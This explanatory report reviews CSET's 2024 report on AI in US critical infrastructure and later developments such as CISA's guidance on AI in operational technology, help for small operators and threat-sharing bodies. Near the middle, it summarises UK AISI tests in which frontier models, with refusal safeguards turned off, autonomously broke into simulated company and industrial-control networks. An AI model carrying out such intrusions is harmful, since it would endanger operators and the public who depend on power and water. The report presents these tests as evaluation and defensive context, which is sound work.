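# CSET's 2024 report "Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI": findings and recommendations

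## What is the report, and what evidence does it rest on?

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, by Crichton, Ji and colleagues, is a report on the use of artificial intelligence in essential systems such as power, water, banking and communications. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2024, four months after a workshop on the subject. Its fifteen authors conclude that AI can help the organisations that run these systems, especially in detecting cyberattacks. They also find that these organisations differ widely in their means to adopt AI, that responsibility for its risks is often unclear, and that guidance is scattered across many documents. They advise caution with generative AI in sensitive or critical tasks, and they make recommendations for federal agencies, whole sectors, individual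 operators and the developers of AI models.

### Basic terms

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Federal policy divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors that cover power, water, food, hospitals, dams and nuclear reactors, among other things. An operator, which Crichton and colleagues also call a "provider", is an organisation that owns or runs part of this infrastructure, such as a nationwide bank or a water company with a few thousand customers. Many operators are private businesses, so federal programmes often depend on their willingness to take part.

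Each sector has at least one federal department or agency responsible for its security, called a Sector Risk Management Agency. The Treasury has this role for financial services, the Department of Energy for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates their work and leads some sectors itself.

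Operators run two kinds of technology. Information technology (IT) is the computers and networks that handle data and business tasks, such as email and billing. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, including the industrial control systems that run pumps, valves and switches. An AI error in IT may let a malicious email through, while an error in OT may interrupt the supply of water or power.

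The report also distinguishes traditional AI from generative AI. Traditional AI is older machine learning that classifies, forecasts or spots anomalies. Defenders of computer networks have used various kinds of AI for decades, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Generative AI produces text, code or other content, and includes the language models behind chatbots. These models can also power AI agents, which carry out tasks and make decisions with some autonomy. Crichton and colleagues still described agents as nascent in 2024.

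### The executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, prompted the report. Section 4.3 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Sector Risk Management Agencies, and other agencies that regulate critical infrastructure, to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and at least once a year after that. The assessments had to cover how AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and to consider remedies.

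The same section required the Treasury to publish a report within 150 days on how financial institutions could manage the cybersecurity risks of AI. Homeland Security had 180 days to write safety and security guidelines for operators, drawing on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Officials were then to take steps towards making suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. When the workshop met in June 2024, the Treasury report and the guidelines had been published, but which parts would become mandatory was still undecided.

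President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, three months after CSET published its report. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda from the previous administration. The revocation ended the order's requirement for yearly assessments.

### The workshop and the authors

CSET held the workshop in person. It brought together federal officials, people from think tanks, industry and academia, and representatives of five of the 16 sectors: communications, information technology, water, energy and financial services. The discussion centred on security in the United States, both against attacks that use AI and against weaknesses or failures in the AI that operators install.

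Marisa Decillis and Luke Richards, two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), sat on two of the panels, "Challenges in Implementing and Securing AI Systems" and "Constructing a Technical Mitigation and Policy Toolkit" (PNNL, 2024). Both then co-wrote the report, and Richards helped write the technical passages on AI that spans IT and OT. So at least some of the people who supplied the evidence also wrote it up. This probably made the report more accurate on technical points, but it also means that the report is partly the participants' own account of what they said.

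Five of the fifteen authors worked at CSET, including the four who organised the workshop. Seven more have a printed affiliation: the two from PNNL, and one each from the bank PNC, Microsoft, the telecommunications company Ericsson, the security company Andesite, and the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of electric utilities. The other three have no printed affiliation. None of the authors is listed as working for a water utility, although water was one of the five sectors and is the report's own example of a sector short of resources. The acknowledgments thank nine other participants without saying where they worked, so someone from a water utility may well have spoken at the workshop.

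Microsoft paid for the workshop and the production of the report, and one of its employees, Patricia Eke, is a co-author. The opening page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Microsoft sells cloud, security and AI products, so it has an interest in how readily operators adopt them. The report's advice to be cautious with generative AI runs against that interest, but other passages fit it better, such as the suggestion that AI sold as a service would help smaller operators. The report also cites a Microsoft security blog for its observation that attackers were already trying out generative AI. None of this shows that Microsoft shaped the conclusions, but it is relevant to the report's advice on what operators should buy.

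### The map of AI uses

Before the workshop, CSET's researchers tried to find out how operators were using AI. They started with the Department of Homeland Security's April 2024 guidelines, which sorted more than 150 uses from all 16 sectors into ten categories, such as forecasting and event detection. The guidelines did not specify the individual uses, so the researchers turned to documents from the Treasury, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Treasury and Energy documents were fairly thorough, but the EPA's were dated and lacked detail, so the researchers used two academic literature reviews to cover the water sector. For finance and energy, they added a journal article and a consultancy's post on Medium. The agencies' own AI inventories were little help because they covered only what the agencies themselves used.

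From this material Crichton and colleagues built a map of three sectors: financial services, water and energy. It leaves out communications and information technology, the other two at the workshop. The map sorts uses into three groups:

- **IT uses** are much the same everywhere. Examples are monitoring networks and flagging suspicious emails. Scanning security logs for anomalies goes back to the 1990s.
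- **OT uses** monitor or control physical systems. Some operators had traditional AI that gave them a better picture of how their infrastructure was running, but adoption was limited, partly for fear of causing errors in critical equipment. Real-time control of energy infrastructure, with humans in the loop, was under consideration for the future.
- **Sector-specific uses** belong to one line of business, such as detecting fraud at a bank or forecasting demand for electricity.

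Within each group, the map separates current or near-term uses from long-term ones, which makes 18 cells for the three sectors. Five are empty, according to a note under the figure. The researchers found no examples of AI in the financial sector's OT, no current or near-term ones in the water sector's IT or OT, and no long-term ones in the energy sector's IT.

An empty cell in the report's map is weak evidence that nobody was using AI in that way. The authors write that AI is often used to detect IT threats, whether at a financial firm or a water facility, yet the map has no current example of AI in a water utility's IT. The most likely explanation is that the sources on water were poor.

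The same caution applies to the most striking result of the background research, that there were "no explicit examples of generative AI being used in OT". Crichton and colleagues complain that their sources often left the type of AI unstated. The Department of Energy's summary, for instance, discussed AI that would direct or assist the control of energy infrastructure without indicating whether the models were generative or traditional. If sources seldom name the type of model, a search of them will seldom turn up generative AI, whether or not operators have it. The result fits participants' reluctance about AI in OT and may well have been right for early 2024, but it is weak evidence on its own and is now dated. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning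 of US critical infrastructure.

A second complaint was that it was often unclear whether operators had a system in production, were considering it, or could only hope for it in the long term. Many uses in the literature existed only in laboratories or other controlled settings. For example, the designers of one irrigation system had built a prototype from real-world data but had not tried it in a field. The researchers also could not tell how many of the thousands of organisations in the three sectors used AI at all.

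Because of these gaps, Crichton and colleagues recommend that the government continue and expand its tracking of AI uses across the sectors, and record for each use what type of model the organisation uses and whether the system is an experiment or in production. They name CISA's annual cross-sector risk assessments as one place to collect this information. The request is modest and well founded. A language model on trial in a laboratory and an anomaly detector running in a power station pose different risks, and a record that lists both only as "AI for operations" is of little use to anyone trying to judge those risks.

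### What federal auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published two months after the report, reviewed all 17 risk assessments that the executive order had called for. Nine agencies had submitted them, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector, elections. The review checked each assessment against six activities that a sound risk assessment should include. All 17 listed uses of AI, 16 set out ways to reduce risk, and 15 fully documented their method. Only one gave any likelihood that a risk would occur. None fully identified the potential risks, fully rated the level of risk, or fully matched remedies to risks.

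This only partly supports CSET's complaint. Most of the agencies told the auditors that they had struggled to identify uses of AI because the uses were changing fast and data on them was lacking, which matches the experience of CSET's researchers. But the auditors did not examine whether the assessments named the type of model or separated production uses from experimental ones. An assessment met their criterion on uses if it identified "potential or actual" ones, so a list that mixed the two could fully meet it. CSET also relied on published material such as the Department of Energy's summary, while GAO had the full assessments, which it treated as potentially sensitive. Those assessments may contain some of the detail that CSET did not find.

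GAO recommended that Homeland Security improve its instructions to the agencies, especially on likelihood and level of risk. The department agreed and planned to issue new guidance by the end of March 2025, but it has not done so. In March 2025 another executive order started a review of infrastructure policy, and the department told GAO that no sector risk assessments could go ahead until the review was complete. As of July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027. The assessments were the most natural place for the tracking CSET had asked for, and they are on hold. Even if they resume, carrying out GAO's recommendation would not by itself add the two details CSET wanted.

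### Limits of the method

The report's findings come from background research and what people said at the workshop. Crichton and colleagues give no attendance figure and report no survey or vote. They chose their four main themes because participants from different sectors and agencies raised them at several points, which the report calls "an indicator of their saliency".

That is a reasonable way to run a workshop. If a banker and an official from an energy agency both describe the same confusion over who is responsible for AI risk, the confusion exists in more than one place, and their details help explain how it arises. Practitioners also know about obstacles that seldom reach the published literature, such as old equipment that produces no usable digital data. The paper also records some disagreements, such as whether operators should report AI incidents through formal or informal channels,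 rather than presenting everything as consensus.

The method cannot show how common a problem is or how much harm it does. A problem that recurs in a discussion is also weaker evidence than one raised in independent reports, because participants respond to one another and to the agenda, and a panel on the challenges of implementing AI will naturally raise challenges. The report says participants "universally agreed" on the need for AI talent, but the reader does not know whether that means twenty people or sixty, or how many of them ran any infrastructure. Decillis later told PNNL that the difficulties of small organisations had stood out in the panel discussions. She is a co-author describing the same event, so her recollection supports the report's account of what was said but adds no separate evidence about small organisations.

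The recommendations need the most careful reading. They are informed proposals, and several point to existing programmes as models, but the report does not measure what those programmes have achieved. Some of the advice is for all 16 sectors, although 11 of them, including health care, transport and food, were not represented at the workshop.

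## What risks and barriers did it find, and does its advice of caution hold up?

The report advises caution with generative AI because of the risks that workshop participants described. Crichton and colleagues sort these risks into two kinds. Attackers may use AI against infrastructure, and the AI that operators install may fail or give attackers a way in. Later evidence supports their caution about AI in operational technology (OT), but much of their 2024 assessment of attackers is now out of date.

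### Attackers who use AI

Several participants worried that AI would help attackers find new ways in, map complicated networks and escape detection. It also made it easier for less skilled attackers to digest large amounts of information before a cyber or physical attack. In 2024 language models were already improving spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular person), and attackers were trying out generative AI for scripting, reconnaissance, translation and other forms of deception. Crichton and colleagues considered these uses "not necessarily game-changing" but fairly helpful across a wide range of tasks.

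"Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI" did not treat AI as a new threat in itself, because capable and motivated attackers were already targeting infrastructure. Its concerns were mostly about the future, when AI might make new attacks possible or existing ones more severe. For instance, AI might show an attacker which systems to disrupt for the greatest effect. According to the report, AI agents might also soon take part in attacks.

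### Risks from an operator's own AI

Suppose a power company buys a language-model tool that advises on generator maintenance. The tool reads temperatures and vibrations from the plant's operational technology (OT), compares them with maintenance records, and alerts engineers on the office network when the generator needs work. Every risk that participants raised about operators' own AI applies to this tool, even though it cannot control the generator.

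One risk is data leakage. An AI vendor may store a plant's readings and network diagrams on its own servers, where a break-in would expose them. Staff may also paste sensitive details into an outside chatbot. Participants from some sectors pointed out that even mapping a network to find out whether an AI tool would be useful creates a document that attackers would want.

The tool also enlarges the company's attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in. Firewalls normally keep IT and OT strictly apart, but this tool needs a connection between them. If that connection carries traffic in both directions, someone who has broken into the office network may be able to reach the plant. For this reason, Crichton and colleagues consider AI that spans IT and OT riskier than AI in either alone.

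The tool may also fail unexpectedly when it receives a combination of readings that was not in its training data. It may give confident but wrong advice, and the company may replace a sound part or run a worn one until it breaks. The engineers will struggle to discover such failures beforehand, because they cannot try every possible input and will not wreck a generator to test the tool. If the tool cannot show how it reached its advice, they also cannot easily tell whether it has detected a failing bearing or a faulty sensor.

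### Barriers to adoption

Participants also described obstacles that could stop an operator from adopting AI even when it would be fully beneficial. Operators in energy, water and communications can take systems offline only for short periods. Many run old machines that produce no usable digital output, so an AI model would have no data to work from. Where AI would control physical equipment, thorough testing may be prohibitively expensive or technically impossible.

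These obstacles make one another worse. An operator that cannot stop its plant cannot easily test new software there, and if it has little digital data, it will also struggle to build a realistic simulation to use instead. Shortages of money and skilled staff add to the difficulty.

Crichton and colleagues also list liability as a barrier, but they say little about it. They mention concern over using customers' data in AI models and the need to comply with different rules in different places. They do not discuss who would pay if staff followed an AI tool's advice and damaged a turbine or cut off a town's water. A careful buyer of the generator tool would want that settled before signing the contract.

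### What the report advises

Crichton and colleagues advise operators to first assess whether they are ready for AI, and suggest the AI Maturity Model from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, as an aid. They recommend a "cautious and measured approach" to generative AI and other newer technologies, particularly for sensitive or mission-critical tasks. They do not extend this caution to older machine learning, which they consider extremely beneficial for detecting anomalies and threats.

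The distinction is sensible, but the advice is vague. The report does not define a sensitive or mission-critical task, or specify what test results or record of safe use would justify relaxing the caution. Operators could therefore cite it to justify either delaying AI use indefinitely or going ahead.

Their advice to AI developers is more specific. Developers should publish basic information about each model in a "model card", which works rather like the nutrition label on food. They should disclose where their training data came from, which most did not do in 2024, as well as the results of evaluations and any known vulnerabilities. They should also work on two properties that people often confuse:

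- **Interpretability** is the ability to analyse the inner workings by which a model reaches a decision. The authors think it may be particularly important for logging and verification.
- **Explainability** means giving an explanation of a model's behaviour after the fact. Its absence is a major deterrent for operators, especially in OT and in services that customers use directly.

The difference matters to the engineer with the generator because an explanation produced afterwards may sound convincing without matching what the model computed. If the model were interpretable, a specialist could check what it computed. Participants acknowledged that neither problem had a ready solution.

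Government's main task is to support AI test facilities and independent evaluators. In 2024, developers carried out many of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders could not check the results. Participants discussed using existing infrastructure test beds or building new ones just for AI, so that researchers could study how models behave in realistic settings. Crichton and colleagues thought the AI Safety Institute at NIST could play a leading part if it had more money and staff, and they wanted all sectors to have access to the facilities. Support for testing is probably the most useful of these recommendations because it addresses the testing barrier. For example, several hundred utilities could share a replica power station for trying out maintenance tools, which a single utility could not build alone.

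### Where AI belongs in OT

The closest later check on the advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The *Principles* use the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme that sorts a company's equipment and networks into levels, from the machinery up to the head office.

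| Purdue level | What it covers | Established or potential uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and other field devices | Source of data to train mainly predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Mainly predictive models that warn of early equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Forecasts of maintenance needs and recommendations to staff |
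| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents to improve business processes; analysis of OT data alongside IT data |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from OT. This describes usual practice and does not forbid other uses. The agencies are firmer about safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property. They conclude that operators "almost certainly" should not let AI such as language models make safety decisions in OT, because these models can fabricate plausible but false information. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question may get different answers, which makes the models harder to test.

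The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. Problems can escalate before staff notice them, and an AI system may be too slow for a process that needs a real-time response. The agencies recognise that human involvement is an imperfect safeguard, because false alarms distract staff and people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They therefore want staff to be able to check AI output against another source, such as a separate vibration sensor or a voltage reading.

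This advice is fairly clear about how the power company should use its generator tool. The plant should send data out, preferably over a one-way link, without giving the tool standing access to OT. The tool should have read-only permissions, its inputs and outputs should be logged, and engineers should make the decisions. If the tool fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual operation. In a similar invented example from the agencies, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The agencies also advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

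The guidance also advises caution and supplies the detail that CSET's report lacked. It is voluntary, and it is still expert judgement, with no failure rates for AI in operational technology. Six companies, several of which sell security products, contributed to it along with Australian infrastructure organisations.

The agencies also describe a problem that CSET's advice does not cover. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. An operator can bring AI into its plant just by replacing a controller, without deciding to adopt AI or assessing its readiness. The agencies recommend that buyers demand details of any AI in a product, ask whether it can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and keep the ability to turn AI features off.

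It is hard to tell how many operators have reached this point, because CISA and its partners describe types of use without counting them. In the power sector, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission included access by AI tools among the lessons from their 2026 security audits, according to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026). That suggests AI tools have become common enough at power companies to concern a regulator, though it does not show that any of them control equipment.

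Progress on explainability has been slower, and the deterrent that participants described in 2024 remained at the end of 2025. CISA and its partners encourage operators to try tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, but they say it is an open question whether such tools would be adequate for OT.

### The UK hacking test

The strongest new evidence on attackers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no weak route left by the designers for the models to find, and its security controls were stronger. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s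 hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the network with a security firm over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

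Several conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the results therefore do not represent the public versions. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI still regards the result as "a floor" on what the models can do.

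An outside evaluation gives some reason for restraint. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but failed against fully hardened targets. The head start in AISI's test may explain part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's tests of evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can break into an unmonitored network may do less well when a security team is watching.

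Zero Energy simulates an office network, so it does not test whether a model could disrupt a physical process. AISI's Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. A version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This success rate is lower, but Cooling Tower more closely resembles the systems that matter most for critical infrastructure.

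These results make the 2024 description of attackers' AI out of date. A model that can carry out a whole intrusion for a few hundred dollars does far more than help with phishing and scripting. Crichton and colleagues anticipated agents, but an operator who planned its defences around their account of AI as a modest aid would now be underprepared.

Their other judgement, that AI alone is not a new threat, has partly held up. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, but found that none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Earlier that month the agency's head, Richard Horne, made much the same argument, warning that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vastly larger scale, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented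 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). So far, the attacks defenders are seeing have changed mainly in speed, scale and cost. But few groups had the skill to break into a well-defended network, and cheap, capable models could give it to many more, so the 2024 report could only ever take limited comfort from the fact that capable attackers already existed.

Safeguards may delay that. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter controls and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users, Thesis9 reports. Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because anyone can download and run them. AISI found that they lagged 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in its 2025 cyber evaluations, and that the gap had since narrowed. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in ability.

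### How fast should operators adopt AI?

Caution could leave operators more exposed if attackers have better AI, because operators may need it for defence. The Trump administration argued in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that operators could stay ahead of emerging threats by continuing to adopt AI for cyber defence. More than 100 firms urged faster adoption in a 2026 open letter. Crichton and colleagues had already made part of this case, writing that smaller operators "can ill afford to be left behind" in using AI for defence.

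Practical evidence supports this side. AISI spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for configuration errors in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Software makers have also been repairing flaws at record rates. Some AI developers now offer help directly to operators. Anthropic, for example, runs a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, and Nozomi Networks, which sells OT security, has joined it.

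But finding a flaw helps only if someone can repair it, and repairs are slow in a plant that seldom stops. Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber argues in *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that OT cannot meet a three-day deadline for installing fixes. He advises owners to reduce what they expose to the internet, which they can do on their own schedule. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an AI agent breaks something, while a water company may lose its supply.

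Robert M. Lee, the head of the OT security company Dragos, wants operators to first learn what equipment is on their OT network and what it is doing. Dragos sells products for this purpose, so Lee has a commercial interest in the advice, but his reasoning is sound. An AI system cannot spot unusual behaviour in a plant that keeps no record of normal behaviour, and without such records staff may be unable to tell an attack from a breakdown.

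The case for adopting AI quickly is therefore strongest in IT, for tools that search logs, review code or flag suspicious messages and leave the decision to staff. A mistake there wastes time and may mean a missed warning. The case is much weaker for AI that would change settings in a plant. The objection to using language models in that role is that they are unreliable, and they remain so even if attackers improve. The UK result adds a reason for caution. If a model can take over an office network from a small foothold, every new link between that network and the plant becomes more dangerous, including the one that feeds the generator tool.

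## Why do small operators fall behind, and how were they to be helped?

Small operators fall behind because they have less money, fewer specialists, poorer data, fewer contacts and less influence than large ones. This difference came up repeatedly at the workshop and is the first finding in CSET's report. The report recommends that sectors and governments help small operators, and that operators share what they learn about AI threats and failures. By December 2026 the government had started or planned several bodies for sharing information, but all of them concentrated on security. Two new schemes for poorly resourced operators had not yet published results.

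### Five gaps

Resources vary both between and within sectors. Financial services has more than the water sector, and a major bank has more than a regional lender.

Crichton and colleagues expect AI to remain concentrated among the organisations with the most money. Some costs of an AI tool, such as connecting it to existing equipment and testing it, are probably not much lower for a small buyer, so a water company with a few thousand customers would pay far more per customer than a city utility.

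The second gap is in talent. People with AI and cybersecurity skills are scarce, and small operators cannot match the salaries other employers offer. Banks and IT companies also have large technical staffs who can support a new AI specialist. A water or electric utility typically has a small IT team, so a specialist there might have no colleague able to check their work.

Data is a harder problem, because money alone does not solve it. An anomaly detector learns from past readings what normal operation looks like, and raises an alarm when new readings differ. Suppose two towns use the same water pump model. One town fills a water tower every night, so its pump runs for hours at a steady speed. The other has no tower, so its pump starts and stops all day as people open their taps. A detector trained on the first town's readings might treat every start in the second as a fault. The staff there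 would soon ignore it, or loosen its settings until it missed real faults.

Small utilities often run old or custom-built OT set up for local needs, so this kind of failure is a real risk for them. Training their own model is often no easier, because old machines produce little digital data and preparing it is slow and expensive.

The fourth gap is in forums where operators can learn from one another. Most sectors have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which organisations exchange information on threats, and a Sector Coordinating Council of leading operators and trade associations. Some have additional forums, such as the Cyber Risk Institute in finance, which helps develop best practices. Without such forums, an operator may have to find out for itself what another operator already knows about a product.

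Finally, small organisations have little say in the standards that others write. These may require staff and budgets that small organisations lack, and may not indicate which practices matter most.

### Why small operators may need AI anyway

These gaps leave small operators the least able to choose, test and supervise an AI tool. Yet Crichton and colleagues argue that small operators need AI for cyber defence, because attackers' AI may make attacks faster, subtler and more sophisticated. A utility with nobody to watch its network at night has much to gain from software that does so, but it also has few people to notice when the software is wrong.

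The report proposes that small operators be able to buy AI as a service, or buy tools adapted to their unusual systems. With a service, the vendor employs the specialists, runs the model and spreads the cost over many customers. But the operator must share data with another company, and someone must still act on alerts, even at night.

Adapted tools address the data gap more directly. However, the report says they would use an operator's data "once properly formatted for AI training", and that formatting is the expensive step. The tools therefore work better for IT than for OT, since a small utility's email and security logs are much like any other organization's, but its pumps may be different.

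### Mutual assistance, shared data and training

Crichton and colleagues also want sectors to expand mutual assistance, in which organisations share staff, knowledge and other resources. Their formal example is the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program, which connects cybersecurity professionals who support participating companies during a cyber emergency.

The programme is a sensible model for emergencies, but the shortage of AI skills is permanent. A small utility needs someone to help it choose a tool, set it up and check it over months. Mutual assistance also works best when only a few members are in trouble at once. If AI lets attackers hit many utilities in the same week, the helpers may be busy defending their own systems.

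Informal assistance may suit everyday needs better. When a large company vets a product or helps write an industry standard, smaller ones can use the result without paying for the work. But the large company may check only what matters to itself, so the report asks large organisations and sector bodies to gather the views of small ones.

Another remedy is for operators to pool sector-specific data, including training data for AI, so that small ones could use models that their own records could not support. Companies may refuse because the data is commercially valuable or because they fear liability. Crichton and colleagues therefore suggest starting with predictive maintenance and cyber defence, where the organisations' interests align. A model trained on data from fifty towns would also be less likely to treat one town's patterns as typical, though it may still fail on a plant unlike any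 of those fifty.

To address the shortage of staff, the report proposes that federal and state governments pay for training programmes, sectors specify the skills they need, and operators retrain their existing staff. Some employees would learn to run AI systems, while others would learn only to use AI tools safely, for instance by keeping sensitive details out of prompts to an outside chatbot. Retraining probably suits small operators better than recruiting, but a water engineer who learns to manage AI systems becomes more attractive to other employers, such as banks, and the report does not discuss how the utility would keep that person.

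### Where should operators report AI failures?

When the workshop met, operators had established channels for reporting cyberattacks but none for reporting AI problems. The right channel depends partly on whether the problem is one of AI security, meaning attacks on or through AI systems, or AI safety, meaning harmful or wrong behaviour such as errors and bias.

Crichton and colleagues recommend the existing ISACs for AI security, since their members already exchange information on attacks. They leave open where safety failures should go, and give arguments for both options:

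- **Joint channels** would reduce overhead and duplication, and would give a fuller picture of the risks. Operators would not have to decide whether a problem concerned safety or security before reporting it.
- **Separate channels** could provide more specialised information and spare each centre from handling too much of it. The ISACs could also keep their focus on security. Aviation already has a centre for sharing safety information, run by MITRE, though it does not focus on AI.

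The case for joint channels is stronger for small operators. If an AI maintenance tool tells a power company to replace a bearing that is in good condition, the engineers may not know at first whether the model made an error or an intruder altered the readings. A small company may have nobody to follow even one channel, while a large one can assign different people to follow two.

Neither arrangement will work until operators know what to report. The report therefore recommends defining an AI incident, setting thresholds for reporting and deciding whether existing cyber reporting channels are enough. A definition borrowed from cybersecurity would not fit well, because some AI failures have no simple patch. Operators would also need to log what led to a failure, how it unfolded and what they did about it.

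The last proposal is a single analysis center for all sectors. It would track where and how operators use AI, assess reports on safety and security, and develop best practices. The center could notice when a gas company and a hospital had the same problem with the same model, which their separate ISACs might miss.

### CIPAC and its successor

In March 2025, five months after CSET published the report, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished the government's main forum for working with operators, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). For nearly two decades, CIPAC had let companies discuss risks with federal officials privately, exempt from the rule that advisory meetings must be open to the public. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research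 institute, reports that the oil and gas sector stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group.

The department announced ANCHOR-CI, the successor to CIPAC, around July 1, 2026. It keeps councils for individual sectors and adds regional councils, cross-sector councils and councils for industries that span several sectors. Industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC, but the director of CISA now makes the final decision on members.

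The new councils could help close two of the five gaps, forums and voice. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive that the agency wanted to give "a voice in the process" to operators without a clear place under CIPAC. But a small utility will gain little from a seat if it cannot spare anyone to attend. FDD warns that more councils could mean duplicate meetings for companies with few staff.

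Companies may also hesitate to speak freely. FDD's brief describes CIPAC's legal protections as intact under ANCHOR-CI, while WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) warns that liability protections are missing. The two may be describing different protections, since FDD's is the exemption from open-meeting requirements. That exemption keeps the public out of meetings, but regulators may still attend.

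### The 2015 law on sharing threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information on cyber threats. It has the same initials as the agency CISA, but "CISA 2015" in headlines refers to the law. The law lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended it to December 11 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

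Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The main obstacle is Rand Paul, chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

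The uncertainty matters because CSET's proposals depend on companies volunteering information that could embarrass them. Each time the law nears expiry, a large bank can ask its lawyers what it may safely share, but a small utility may decide to share nothing. Even a permanent renewal would probably do little for reports of AI safety failures, because the law concerns cyber threats.

Federal officials are still looking for ways to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. An AI task force discussed the problem on November 12, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story.

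### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The closest match to CSET's proposed analysis center exists only as a plan. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information on AI security threats across all sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026 Andersen said a draft memo was going through the government and there was no timeline. One aim of the talks was to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. As of early December, there was still no public sign of a launch.

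The AI-ISAC would provide the cross-sector view CSET requested, but only for security. Its stated purpose doesn't cover bad maintenance advice from a model that no one has attacked, or a record of where operators use AI. Its members would probably be AI companies, which would brief the government, and federal agencies could then alert operators. Small operators would benefit from the warnings but might have little say in the AI-ISAC's work.

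Gold Eagle, by contrast, is already running. The administration launched this clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in July 2026, with the Treasury leading and CISA among the agencies that help run it. AI tools now find flaws faster than software makers can sort through the reports. Gold Eagle is meant to check the reports, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are most urgent and help distribute the fixes. According to the White House (2026), it had begun taking in vulnerabilities from several sectors by the launch.

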